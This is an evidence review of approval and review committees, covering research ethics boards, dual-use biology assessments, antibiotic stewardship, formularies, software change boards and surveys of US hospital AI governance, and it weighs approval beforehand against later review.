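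These figures do not yield a kappa for verdicts, because each exercise used only one project. They show how far opinions differed about that project, but not whether the committees could tell good projects from bad ones. The organisers may also have chosen unusually contentious cases. The committees' concerns were least consistent for the herbal trial, and Trace and Kolstoe thought this was probably because it involved alternative medicine.

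The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal trial raised 130 different concerns, but only eight of these came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe conclude that committees probably spend much of their time on less significant issues. That seems fair for preferences about leaflet wording, but a rare concern can be the most important one. If only one committee in 15 noticed the laboratory van, that discovery would count as inconsistency by this measure.

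The audits were also somewhat artificial. Committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers. Some seemed to overcompensate by raising a great many points, while others raised surprisingly few. The committees that reviewed the feeding trial did not know it was a test, and most spoke to a researcher.

Conditions varied widely in the United States too. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, describes a study that needed approval at 43 sites. Its designers intended it to qualify for expedited review, which does not need a meeting of the full board. Ten sites granted this, 31 required full review, one exempted the study and one rejected it as too risky. Nearly all the sites therefore let the study go ahead in some form, but 23 required consent-form sections that did not apply to it. Twelve sites requested changes that directly increased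 the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed a smaller project, a study of ways to improve care, through 14 review boards. Twelve boards used expedited review and two held a full meeting, and 11 of the 14 sites required documented consent. The boards took 14 days on average to approve the study, while the researchers at each site had taken 45 days to submit it. Disagreement between boards may therefore be a smaller problem for routine research than the more contentious projects suggest.

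### Experts working alone

A committee's verdict may depend on its membership because experts disagree before they ever meet. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to judge how far the results of four real projects could be misused. The projects came from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology:

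- using insects to spread a virus that protects crops from bacteria
- making proteins from building blocks outside the standard set
- helping a fungus to evade the immune defences of cockroaches
- engineering bacteria to produce psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug

Participants read a four- to eight-page description of each project they assessed and answered questions adapted from US government guidance. They then rated the risk from 1 to 5 and said whether they would recommend each of eight safeguards, which ranged from extra training to stopping the project. They could assess as many projects as they liked, so the number of expert reviewers per project varied from 8 to 11.

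The experts' risk ratings spanned four of the five grades for two of the projects. Greene and colleagues had expected experts to agree with one another more than students did, because experts share a body of knowledge, but found no evidence of this. The expert group was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

Two randomly chosen experts who assessed the same project agreed, on average, on about 60% of the safeguards, which is barely more than chance would produce. The experts recommended an average of 2.4 of the eight safeguards, or about 30%, and two people who each recommended 30% of them at random would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. A rough estimate of kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only 0.05.

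Agreement was higher on whether to modify or stop a project (81%), mainly because few experts wanted to do either, than on the other six safeguards (53%). Some disagreements may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Greene and colleagues counted "seriously consider" as a recommendation but not the milder "could consider it". The figures may also leave out some disagreements, since an expert who thought a safeguard essential counted as agreeing with one who only wanted the team to consider it seriously.

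Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project endorsed stopping it, as did one of eight for the psilocybin project. Greene and colleagues used these figures to estimate how often a panel of five, the smallest that US policy allows for such reviews, would contain nobody who wanted to stop the project:

- insect project: (1 − 2/8)⁵ = 23.7%
- psilocybin project: (1 − 1/8)⁵ = 51.3%

Two institutions could therefore recruit equally experienced panels and have quite different discussions, because only one panel happened to include a dissenter. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on the opinions of two people in one case and one person in the other. If only 10% of experts wanted to stop the insect project, a panel of five would have no dissenter 59% of the time.

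All these people worked alone, and Greene and colleagues expect groups to vary less because members can share what they know. The reviewers also could not ask the project teams for more information, and several said they needed it. The projects were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, so reviewers would probably disagree less about ordinary research than they did in this study. However, discussion may make a group that already agrees more confident, which would make a missing dissenter matter more.

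### Local tailoring or noise

Institutions review proposals locally because places differ, so some disagreement between committees may mean they are doing their job. A hospital whose laboratory closes at ten should not necessarily make the same decision about the sepsis program as one whose laboratory runs all night. The limit on accuracy calculated earlier would not apply to these two hospitals, because the right answer would be different for each.

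Review board members often make this argument. In interviews for *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, several said that only a local board could reflect its community's values. One administrator worried that without a local board, no community member would be there to say "This will never fly in my community." But the differences between boards seemed to reflect institutional history and the personalities of chairs and outspoken members more than community values.

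Some differences between boards have legitimate local causes. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* covers an international study of hospitals in poorer countries. Of the 60 boards whose answers were recorded, 44 allowed the researchers to proceed without individual consent and 16 did not. Consent laws differ between countries, and a board cannot waive its country's law.

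Other differences are harder to explain this way. Whether a section of a consent form applies to a study does not depend on the city. In the feeding trial, the three committees that refused all objected to enrolling babies by default, with parents able to opt out, and two thought this wrong for any randomised trial. This is a disagreement about principle, and the principle is unlikely to hold in only some parts of England.

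The disagreements that Angell and colleagues found are also unlikely to come mostly from local differences, because their three committees served the same region. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) examined the committees' 54 decision letters about the same 18 applications. The committees raised problems with informed consent most often, followed by scientific design, and mentioned community considerations least often. These categories may hide some local knowledge, since a request for a leaflet in a language spoken nearby could be counted as a comment on consent. Even so, it would be surprising if community concerns explained most of the disagreement.

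Sending one proposal to committees in different places cannot separate tailoring to local conditions from noise, meaning variation unrelated to the case or the place. A better design would have two independent panels at each site review the same cases. Suppose panels at the same hospital agree 90% of the time, while panels at different hospitals agree 70% of the time. The panels at one hospital share its patients, staff and equipment, so their 10% disagreement cannot reflect local conditions. Local tailoring can therefore explain at most 20 of the 30 percentage points of disagreement between hospitals. Some of those 20 points might instead come from institutional habits, such as a legal department's caution.

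Researchers could also vary the local facts. They could give AI committees a file on the sepsis program and a description of an imaginary hospital, and ask each committee to decide for the hospital. The file would have two versions, both stating that the program treats a missing blood test as normal. In one version the hospital's laboratory would run all night, while in the other it would close at ten and send samples across town. If committees with the second version more often refused the program or restricted it at night, they would be responding to local conditions. If verdicts varied just as much among committees with identical files, the variation would be noise.

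This experiment would also show how often committees found a fault that takes both technical and domain knowledge to detect, which measuring agreement alone would not show. But the task would be easier than usual, because every committee would have both facts in writing.

### What reduces disagreement

Talking to the applicant seems to resolve some disagreements. Nine of the 12 committees that reviewed the feeding trial objected to a statement about the benefits of taking part in research, and eight of them later accepted different wording. Ten committees asked for written replies, and eight approved the trial after receiving them. The researchers chose to defend the opt-out design, and the committees that thought it unethical did not change their minds. Dialogue therefore helped with misunderstandings and wording but did little to resolve a conflict of principle. It also moved most committees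 towards approval, which might reflect better information or a persuasive applicant.

Standard forms have had less obvious success. The Health Research Authority gave its committees a review template with ten headings, such as informed consent and the balance of risks and benefits. All the minutes about the sleeping boxes followed the template, but they often recorded no issues under a heading and then raised one elsewhere. Opinions still differed, and this exercise can't show whether the template reduced the differences. In Greene and colleagues' study, students rated each project before and after answering the detailed questions from the government guidance. Their average ratings hardly changed, but the averages don't show whether the students' ratings moved closer together.

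Clearer definitions might help when reviewers interpret the same question differently. Experts rated the psilocybin project's risk at 1.8 on average, while students rated it at 3.5. Greene and colleagues suspect that the groups disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as the kind of misuse they were asked to assess. If so, a sentence in the instructions could remove much of the difference. An AI committee could similarly tell its members whether "risk" includes the extra work that false alarms create.

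Greene and colleagues also propose turning near-unanimous judgements into default rules. Participants recommended stronger security for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, so reviewers might require it for all research on psychoactive compounds unless a researcher asks for an exception. This would leave reviewers more time for harder questions, but four projects are too few to justify many such rules.

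The most drastic remedy is to have only one committee. Since 2018, NIH has required the multi-site studies it funds to use a single review board, according to the think tank IFP. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* explains that the aim is to reduce duplicated work and speed up approval, although institutions must first agree on a board and accept its decisions.

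Using a single board ends disagreement between sites but does not necessarily lead to better decisions, and no other board can notice its mistakes. If one board had reviewed the study that went to 43 sites, the consent forms would probably have been more consistent. But if that board had been one of the two that insisted on riskier procedures, participants at every site would have faced the added risk.

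## Outcome studies of approval and later review

To learn whether an approval scheme is worth having, researchers have to compare what happens with and without it, because two committees could agree about every proposal without helping anyone. Researchers have made this comparison most often for antibiotics, and less often for drug formularies and the boards that approve changes to company software.

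The reliability of the results depends mainly on the study's design. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or hospitals get the scheme, so other differences tend to even out. A before-and-after study compares an institution with its own past, and something else may have changed in the meantime. Researchers can reduce this problem by tracking the trend for many months before and after the change, or by also tracking a drug that the change did not affect. Correlations between institutions are the weakest evidence, because institutions choose their own rules. A health plan may tighten its formulary because its drug bills are already high, and the high bills will then look like a result of the tight formulary.

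### Antibiotic stewardship

Antibiotic stewardship is a hospital's effort to give patients antibiotics only when they need them, and then to give the right drug for the right length of time. Doctors often choose a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which kills many kinds of bacteria, when a narrower one would work, and this encourages resistant bacteria. Stewardship teams often combine two professions. The team at the University of Maryland Medical Center consisted of a pharmacist trained in infectious diseases and a part-time infectious-disease physician, who monitored orders in real time and intervened when necessary (Standiford, Chan and colleagues, 2012, *Antimicrobial stewardship at a large tertiary care academic medical center*).

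A team can require doctors to get its approval before giving certain drugs. It can also let doctors start treatment without approval. The team then reviews the prescription, usually within two or three days, and recommends continuing, changing or stopping it.

A stewardship team decides about one patient's prescription, while an AI committee decides about a product that staff may use thousands of times. Stewardship also divides knowledge differently. The pharmacist and the infection specialist both understand the drugs, and the treating doctor knows the patient and the ward. Technical and contextual knowledge are therefore combined mainly when the team talks to the prescriber, rather than within the team.

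The best summary of the evidence is a 2017 Cochrane review by Davey and colleagues, *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*. It covers 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials. The table gives the pooled results of the trials.

| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Without the scheme | With the scheme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment follows hospital policy | 29 | 23,394 | 43% | 58% |
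| Length of antibiotic treatment | 14 | 3,318 | 11.0 days | 1.95 days shorter |
| Deaths | 28 | 15,827 | 11% | 11% |
| Length of hospital stay | 15 | 3,834 | not stated | 1.12 days shorter |

Most of the trials (62%) had a high risk of bias, but the main results were similar in the better ones. Davey and colleagues thought further trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship were unlikely to change their conclusions. Limiting resistant bacteria is the main reason for stewardship, but its effect on resistance varied too much between studies to estimate reliably.

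These results are less informative about approval than they look, because the 29 trials of compliance mostly tested enablement, which gives doctors advice or feedback. Davey and colleagues separated this from restriction, which uses rules to limit what doctors can prescribe. Much of the evidence on restriction comes from time series, which track prescribing before and after a change. Those studies suggest that restriction works too, and works better when the hospital combines it with advice. So there is very good evidence that expert advice improves prescribing, and somewhat weaker evidence that the power to refuse a prescription does.

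### Approval beforehand or review afterwards

Two studies at large teaching hospitals compared prior approval with later review directly, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

*Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) examines a policy change at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Until June 2009, doctors needed prior approval for many antibiotics. The hospital then lifted this requirement for three heavily used drugs and had its stewardship team review those prescriptions afterwards. The study included 55,336 patients and compared the 24 months before the change with the 24 months after.

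Before the change, use of the broad-spectrum drugs in the study was falling each month by 4.00 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient spending one day in hospital). After the change, it rose by 0.80 a month. The abstract gives the difference between these trends, 4.80, which a reader could easily mistake for the monthly rise. A commentary by Jenkins (2015) helps to clarify the distinction. Patients' stays also became longer after the change.

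Before the change, total antimicrobial use was falling each month by 9.75 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days. The difference afterwards was 9.65. If that figure is also a difference between trends, total use stopped falling rather than rose. The fall might have stopped anyway, because few hospitals could keep it up for another two years. Over two years it adds up to 234 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days, about a quarter of total use at some community hospitals.

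The evidence from the comparison drugs, which still needed prior approval, is mixed. Use of other broad-spectrum antibiotics did not change significantly, which suggests that the new policy caused the rise in use of the drugs it released from prior approval. But the trend in antifungal use also turned upwards, and Jenkins concluded that something besides the policy may have affected prescribing.

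Tamma and colleagues (2017) used a crossover design with four medical teams at one hospital. Two teams worked under prior approval for four months while the other two had later review, and then they swapped. About 2,700 patients were admitted under each arrangement, and more than a quarter of them received antibiotics. Use fell while teams had later review and stayed roughly level while they had prior approval. Infection specialists also judged whether each patient's treatment followed the guidelines:

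| Treatment that did not follow guidelines | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prior approval | 34% | 41% |
| Later review | 57% | 36% |

Prior approval produced a much better first choice. That advantage was gone by the third day, probably because laboratory results had arrived and nobody was systematically checking whether the first choice still made sense.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. In Pennsylvania the hospital stopped controlling the first choice of drug and reviewed only three drugs, on weekdays. In Tamma's study, any antibiotic the teams prescribed could be reviewed. The Pennsylvania study also followed prescribing for two years after the change, long enough for the novelty of a new review scheme to wear off, while Tamma's teams had each arrangement for only four months. Neither result seems a good reason to choose one method everywhere.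 Jenkins suggests using both where a hospital has the resources, with approval to get the first choice right and a review after 48 to 72 hours to narrow or stop the treatment.

Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, tried to repeat the comparison at four hospitals in North Carolina. The hospitals refused to introduce strict prior approval. Their leaders believed that doctors did not want restrictions, and they would not impose any unless infection specialists were always available. The researchers instead tested a milder version, in which the patient could have the first dose before a pharmacist reviewed the order. Each hospital spent six months using this version and six months using later review.

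With later review, antibiotic use was 4% lower than in the same months of the previous year (a fall of 40.1 days per 1,000 patient-days, 95% confidence interval 8.6 to 71.7). With the milder form of approval, it hardly changed. Pharmacists judged 41% of prescriptions inappropriate at the later review, compared with 20% at the earlier one. This may reflect better information rather than greater care, since results from bacterial cultures, which help to show which drug will work, were available for 53% of the later reviews but only 28% of the earlier ones. A prescription can be sensible when it is approved and wrong a few days later, which more expertise at the time of approval would not reveal. An AI committee likewise cannot fully foresee how staff will use a chat assistant.

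Later review also has weaknesses, because doctors can ignore the advice or avoid the reviewer. In Anderson's study, doctors followed all of the advice in 54% of the later reviews, compared with 64% of the earlier ones. Of the doctors who answered a survey question about avoidance, 31% said they had chosen a different antibiotic at least once to avoid dealing with the pharmacist.

Most hospitals seem to prefer later review. In *Antimicrobial stewardship programs in a network of Canadian acute care hospitals*, 90% of the hospitals with a programme used later review and 37% required prior approval for particular drugs. Among the US children's programmes in *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, 53% relied mainly on later review, 42% on a mixture and 5% on prior approval. These figures reflect what doctors will accept and hospitals can staff more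 than what works best.

### Newer trials

*Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Livorsi, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a disappointing result from a large trial on antibiotics that patients take home from hospital. Stewardship teams reviewed patients who were on antibiotics and due to leave within 48 hours, and gave feedback to their doctors. Ten hospitals began without this scheme and introduced it in random order, one hospital every two weeks. At eight of the ten, a pharmacist and a physician led the stewardship programme together.

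Across 21,842 admissions, the scheme had no detectable effect on the share of patients who went home with antibiotics (21.9% before and 21.8% after) or on how long they took them. Yet the teams believed that doctors had accepted 90% of their 1,578 recommendations.

The kind of advice given explains part of this result. Only 44% of the recommendations were about how long to continue the drug or whether to stop it. The rest were mostly about which drug to use, the dose, or whether to give it by mouth, and good advice on these points would not show up in the trial's main measure. Treatment did improve among selected patients with uncomplicated infections. Eight of the hospitals had also been reviewing antibiotics on the same wards before the trial, so there may have been less to correct. Even so, the trial suggests that how often people take a committee's advice can be a misleading measure of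 its success.

Gohil's *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* reports on another trial, INSPIRE, which had better results without requiring doctors to get permission. The computer system that doctors use to order drugs recommended a standard antibiotic for pneumonia patients who were unlikely to have a resistant infection. The hospitals also gave doctors education and feedback. Use of broader antibiotics in the first days of treatment was 28% lower than in hospitals with routine stewardship, and patients did not stay longer or move to intensive care sooner.

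ContagionLive (2025) reported a later analysis, which found that the reduction lasted beyond those first days because doctors tended to keep patients on the drug they had started with. If first choices are this persistent, there is a good case for influencing them early, whether or not anyone has the power to refuse them. The prompts also delivered specialist knowledge while the doctor, who knew the patient, was deciding. That may be an easier way to combine the two kinds of knowledge than a meeting, at least for a common decision with a well-understood answer.

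The benefits of review may end when the reviews stop. *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention on inappropriate carbapenem prescribing* describes a university hospital where infection specialists visited the bedside to discuss prescriptions for carbapenems, which are powerful broad-spectrum antibiotics. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11% in the first month. The rate later jumped by 14.9%, most likely when the visits stopped after six months. Hospitals may also drop a scheme for reasons unrelated to its results. Hospitals in Calgary ended prior approval in 2022 because of a new records system and a move to common rules across the province, according to *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing*.

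### What formularies change

A formulary can change what doctors prescribe, and the most encouraging example is Stockholm's Wise List, a short list of medicines recommended by the region's drug committee. Between 2005 and 2015, the share of primary-care prescribing that followed the list's core recommendations rose from 80% to 90%, and the gap between practices narrowed from 32% to 13%, according to Eriksen, Ovesjö and colleagues (2017), in *Primary care physicians report high trust in and usefulness of the Stockholm …*.

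It is hard to say how much of this the list itself achieved, because there was no comparison region and the region also trained doctors, sent them feedback on their prescribing and marketed the list to patients. From 2008 it also paid a small bonus to health centres that followed the list more than 80% of the time and wrote a report on their prescribing. When Eriksen and colleagues surveyed primary-care doctors, 97% of those who answered trusted the list, but 51% also said they had to use it because it affected their centre's finances. Only 28% of the doctors responded, and those who disliked the list may have been less likely to do so.

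*Understanding the effects of a decentralized budget on physicians' compliance with guidelines for statin prescription* reports similar changes elsewhere in Sweden, in the county of Scania. After the drug committee published guidelines, doctors increasingly prescribed the recommended statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), and differences between health centres narrowed slightly.

The Swedish committees had a mixed membership from the start. The first, set up at Karolinska Hospital in 1961, depended on clinicians, clinical pharmacologists and pharmacists working together, according to *Clinical pharmacology in Stockholm 50 years*. The same history gives an example of what the technical members could add. Pharmacologists at another Stockholm hospital showed that patients were not absorbing some frequently used drugs. The doctors who prescribed these drugs had presumably seen many patients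 take them without discovering this.

None of this shows that patients became healthier. Doctors who follow the list prescribe drugs that the committee considers effective and good value, so better health is plausible if the committee is right. The savings are more plausible, because the list often recommends cheap generic drugs first.

A much-disputed American study, *Intended and unintended consequences of HMO cost-containment strategies* (Horn and colleagues, 1996), suggested that strict formularies could backfire. It followed nearly 13,000 patients with common conditions, such as asthma and high blood pressure, in six health plans. Patients in plans with tighter formularies tended to use more care, including more visits to doctors, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill they were. Perhaps some patients could not get the drug that suited them, did badly on the substitute and went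 back to the doctor.

Each plan sets its own formulary, and the study covered only six plans. Data on thousands of patients make the averages within each plan precise, but don't establish whether the formulary caused the differences between plans. The plans may also have differed in their doctors' habits, their other rules and how easily members could get an appointment, and with so few plans, several of these differences could coincide with strictness by chance. The finding is a good reason to count hospital visits as well as drug bills when judging a formulary, but it is not strong evidence that restrictions generally make patients need more care.

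### Software change-approval boards

Many companies require a change advisory board, often made up of managers and people from other teams, to approve software changes before release. DORA, a research programme that Google has owned since 2018, has surveyed software workers about this practice for years. Many critics of approval boards cite its findings.

In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim, who led the early research, report that teams that needed outside approval released changes less often and took longer to put them into use and to restore service after a failure. External approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. In DORA's 2019 report, respondents whose organisations required this kind of approval were 2.6 times as likely to belong to the lowest-performing group.

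The researchers measured all this with questionnaires. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about their approval process, and chose from ranges for how often their team released software, how long changes and repairs took, and how many changes caused problems. The same person therefore usually described both the process and the results, so someone frustrated by a slow board might give negative answers about both.

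Part of the association is also true almost by definition, because the time a change spends waiting for the board is part of the time it takes to reach users. A board that meets every week will lengthen that time even if its decisions are excellent. The failure rate is the more interesting result, since preventing failures is the main reason for having a board. But rough estimates from a questionnaire could easily hide a modest benefit. Companies may also create boards after serious failures, or because they run banks or hospitals, where failures do more harm. If boards are more common where the work is riskier, an equal failure rate could mean that boards help.

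DORA's commercial position is another reason for caution. It began as a company that sold assessments to software organisations, and Google and other sponsors of its reports sell tools for releasing software quickly. The results suit these sponsors and are hard for outsiders to check, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Forsgren and colleagues' explanation is still persuasive. A manager who has never worked on a complicated program is unlikely to find its faults by reading a summary of a change. They recommend that teammates review each other's changes during development, supported by automated tests. This moves the decision to people with technical understanding, and it works best when they also know how customers use the product. The surveys are evidence against approval by people far from the work. They provide little evidence about boards that combine both kinds of knowledge, because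 they did not compare them with boards that had only one.

### The costs of delay and wrongful refusal

Delay can harm patients. Davey and colleagues found one trial and six other studies that raised concerns about restrictive antibiotic schemes, including late treatment and a loss of trust between infection specialists and ward doctors, although they rated this evidence as low-certainty. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* warns that prior approval may delay the first dose and may push doctors towards other antibiotics if nobody gives them feedback. Giving the first dose before the review, as the North Carolina hospitals did, removes most of the danger of delay, but reviewers then have no control over which antibiotic the patient gets first.

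Approval can also delay changes that make patients safer. The North Carolina hospitals took a median of 95 days to approve the stewardship schemes themselves, mainly because pharmacy committees, administrators and medical executives had to consider them. At the rate of improvement the study measured for later review, a 95-day delay at all four hospitals would mean about 1,800 unnecessary days of antibiotic treatment. This figure is rough because the true improvement could have been much smaller or larger, and the hospitals needed some of that time to prepare anyway.

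Wrongful refusals are harder to count because they leave little evidence. Someone may eventually notice the patients missed by a bad sepsis program that a committee approved, but nobody can identify the patients whom a good program would have saved if the committee hadn't refused it. The mortality figures in the Cochrane review are somewhat reassuring about antibiotics, because deaths would probably have risen if stewardship teams had often kept patients from drugs they needed. But most of those trials tested advice, which a worried doctor could ignore.

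A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much delays and mistaken decisions can matter. Suppose hospitals consider 100 AI tools, of which 80 would help patients and 20 would harm them. Each helpful tool does one unit of good per month of use, and the hospitals look at the total after two years. A committee that reviews the tools before use takes three months, rejects 15 of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects 8 of the helpful ones. Alternatively, the hospitals start using every tool immediately and review them all after six months, with the same accuracy.

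| Net benefit over 24 months | A harmful tool does 1 unit of harm a month | A harmful tool does 3 units of harm a month |
|---|---:|---:|
| No review | 1,440 | 480 |
| Approval beforehand | 1,407 | 1,197 |
| Review after six months | 1,566 | 1,146 |

In the first column, approval beforehand scores slightly worse than no review. The committee catches three-quarters of the harmful tools, but the benefit lost through the delay and the eight wrongful refusals outweighs the harm it prevents. If the committee could decide in one month instead of three, the score for approval beforehand would rise to 1,541. In the second column, approval beforehand does best, because six months of harm from a bad tool outweighs the benefit of starting early.

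The example understates the value of later review, since reviewers who have watched a tool in use should judge it more accurately than a committee that has only read about it. It also understates the value of approval beforehand, because it assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops at withdrawal. A leak of patient records can happen all at once, and its harm can continue after the hospital withdraws the tool. Approval beforehand is most valuable for severe or irreversible harms, and later review for faults that appear only in use and are easy to correct.

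### Mixed expertise or any gate at all

Almost none of these studies can show whether mixing expertise itself helped, because most compare a scheme with no scheme, or review at one time with review at another. When a mixed team improves prescribing, the cause might be the mix of expertise, the skill of one member, or doctors knowing that someone will check.

Some results suggest that an approval step works well enough with one kind of expert. ContagionLive's *Making Lemonade Out of Lemons* describes two facilities that, after drug shortages, required doctors to consult an infection specialist about carbapenems, a group of broad-spectrum antibiotics. Doctors started patients on two of the main carbapenems 65% less often at one facility and 45% less often at the other. Deaths within 30 days did not change. Use of several other broad-spectrum antibiotics did not change either, so doctors do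 not seem to have simply switched to those. This was a before-and-after comparison, but the effect was large and lasted for years.

The pharmacists in North Carolina had even less support. They received an average of 2.7 hours of training for the study, and two of the four hospitals had no infectious-disease physician for them to consult. Antibiotic use still fell a little under later review. A hospital that cannot assemble a full team can probably do some good with one trained reviewer.

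A study by Gross and colleagues, summarised by CERTs (2001), a US government research programme, is a closer test of combined expertise. It compared an antibiotic management team with infectious-disease fellows, who are doctors in specialist training. Both could influence prescribing, so the study did not simply compare approval with no approval. Antibiotic costs were lower in the cases the team managed. But the fellows were still learning, so the team's greater experience could explain the difference as easily as its combination of skills. The hospital responded by adding fellows to the team and having its director check their recommendations. CERTs noted that a randomised trial was still needed.

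Whether doctors accept advice may also depend on who gives it. In *How does the antimicrobial stewardship provider role affect prospective audit and feedback acceptance*, Hammond, Kabbani and colleagues (2024) found that doctors at a Canadian hospital fully accepted 598 of 731 recommendations (82%), and were more likely to accept them when a physician had done the review. The physicians may have given better advice, handled different cases or had more standing with other doctors. If standing explains the difference, a pharmacist who knows exactly what to change could still need a physician to get it done.

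Anderson and colleagues also describe a trial that randomised 15 community hospitals in one health system to different forms of antibiotic stewardship. Antibiotic use fell most in hospitals that combined later review with strict prior approval overseen by infection-trained clinicians. This trial has the strongest design of these studies, but those hospitals received more expertise and stricter approval together, so it cannot separate their effects.

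A trial could separate them by giving every hospital the same approval step and varying only who makes the decision. In some hospitals a pharmacist would decide, in some an infection specialist, and in some the two together after discussion. In a fourth group, both would review each case separately, and either could object. If joint discussion did no better than separate reviews, the benefit would come from having a second reviewer. If it did better, the reviewers would be finding problems together that neither could find alone, such as how the sepsis program treats a blood test that is still on its way to the lab. The same design would work for AI committees, with a data scientist and a nurse in place of the pharmacist and the specialist, although the trial would need many hospitals to detect a fault that occurs in only a few tools.

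## Surveys and reports on hospital AI committees

There is much less evidence on hospital AI committees than on antibiotic stewardship. National surveys show how many US hospitals have a committee, and a committee's own documents describe how it is supposed to work, but neither shows whether patients do better. England relies on a trained clinician in each organisation instead of a committee, and researchers there have counted how often the required review leaves a written record.

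### The national survey

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals every year about their information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of non-federal acute-care hospitals. In 2024, 71% of these hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023. The association asked the hospitals that used predictive AI who was accountable for evaluating it.

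| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI, 2024 | Share of hospitals using it |
|---|---:|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| The committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Hospitals could name more than one group, and 74% did. Chang and colleagues compare this to finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three successive lines of defence. The comparison holds only if each group knows which checks it must make. Otherwise, IT staff might assume that the department's leaders have tried the sepsis program on the ward, while the leaders assume that IT has tested it.

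These answers don't show how many hospitals combine technical and local knowledge. If 60% name department leaders and 41% name IT staff, the share naming both could be from 1% to 41%. A dedicated committee might include both kinds of people or only executives.

The survey also asked how many of its predictive models each hospital had evaluated.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
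|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Monitored some or a few after launch | not asked | 20% |

The share of hospitals doing any evaluation rose only slightly, from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from hospitals that already checked some of their models and began checking most of them. Part of it could also reflect which hospitals replied, since the response rate fell from 58% to 51%. Chang and colleagues did weight the answers to adjust for differences between hospitals that replied and those that did not.

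### What one respondent can report

One person answers the survey for each hospital. It goes to the chief executive, with a request that whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT complete it, typically the chief information officer. That person should know which software the hospital runs but is less likely to know whether anyone on the wards tested it, and may be reporting on their own department's work.

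In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, 18% whether it monitored them after launch, and 21% whether it had evaluated them for bias. Only about 5% said that their hospital had evaluated no models for bias, so about four times as many did not know whether it had. If the person who knows most about a hospital's IT does not know whether anyone tested its models for bias, the people who approve new models may not have seen the results either.

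The survey probably also overstates the number of committees. Its questions covered the hospital or its health system, and more than three-quarters of the hospitals that responded in 2024 belonged to a multi-hospital system. A committee serving 12 hospitals could therefore appear in the results 12 times.

Having a committee also doesn't mean that it does its job well. Some biosafety committees existed for years while holding few meetings or none, and a survey of only whether universities had committees would have counted them. The AI survey is somewhat better because it covers evaluation on the hospital's own data, but a respondent could give the same answer for a six-month test as for a quick look at 50 old records.

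### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, has spread much faster than predictive AI did. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. By 2025, 77% used it, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

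These two figures exaggerate the growth, because the 2024 survey covered only tools built into the electronic record, while the 2025 survey also covered separate ones. Use of built-in tools alone rose from 31.5% to 61%. That is only slightly above the previous year's projection for the same tools, since 56% of hospitals said in 2024 that they already used them or would within a year, although Richwine and colleagues write that adoption far exceeded projections.

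Even so, use nearly doubled in a year. The most common application, used by 73% of hospitals in 2025, was ambient documentation, in which a program listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals also used AI to draft messages to patients (42%), write discharge summaries (34%) and summarise patients' charts when nurses change shifts (33%). Hospitals that used any AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 applications listed, so their committees have to keep track of tools that do very different jobs, often from several suppliers. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from a third party and 61% had tools from the company that makes their electronic record.

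About 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI. These hospitals may be starting with the technology that is harder to evaluate, without having practised evaluating the easier one. Richwine and colleagues measured adoption but not evaluation, so their results do not show how many of the new tools were reviewed before use.

### Which hospitals evaluate least

Chang and colleagues found that small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to evaluate their models on local data. The same was true of hospitals that did not use the leading brand of electronic record, and of critical access hospitals, which have around 25 beds or fewer and are mostly far from any other hospital. These are largely the same hospitals that use less predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in a system.

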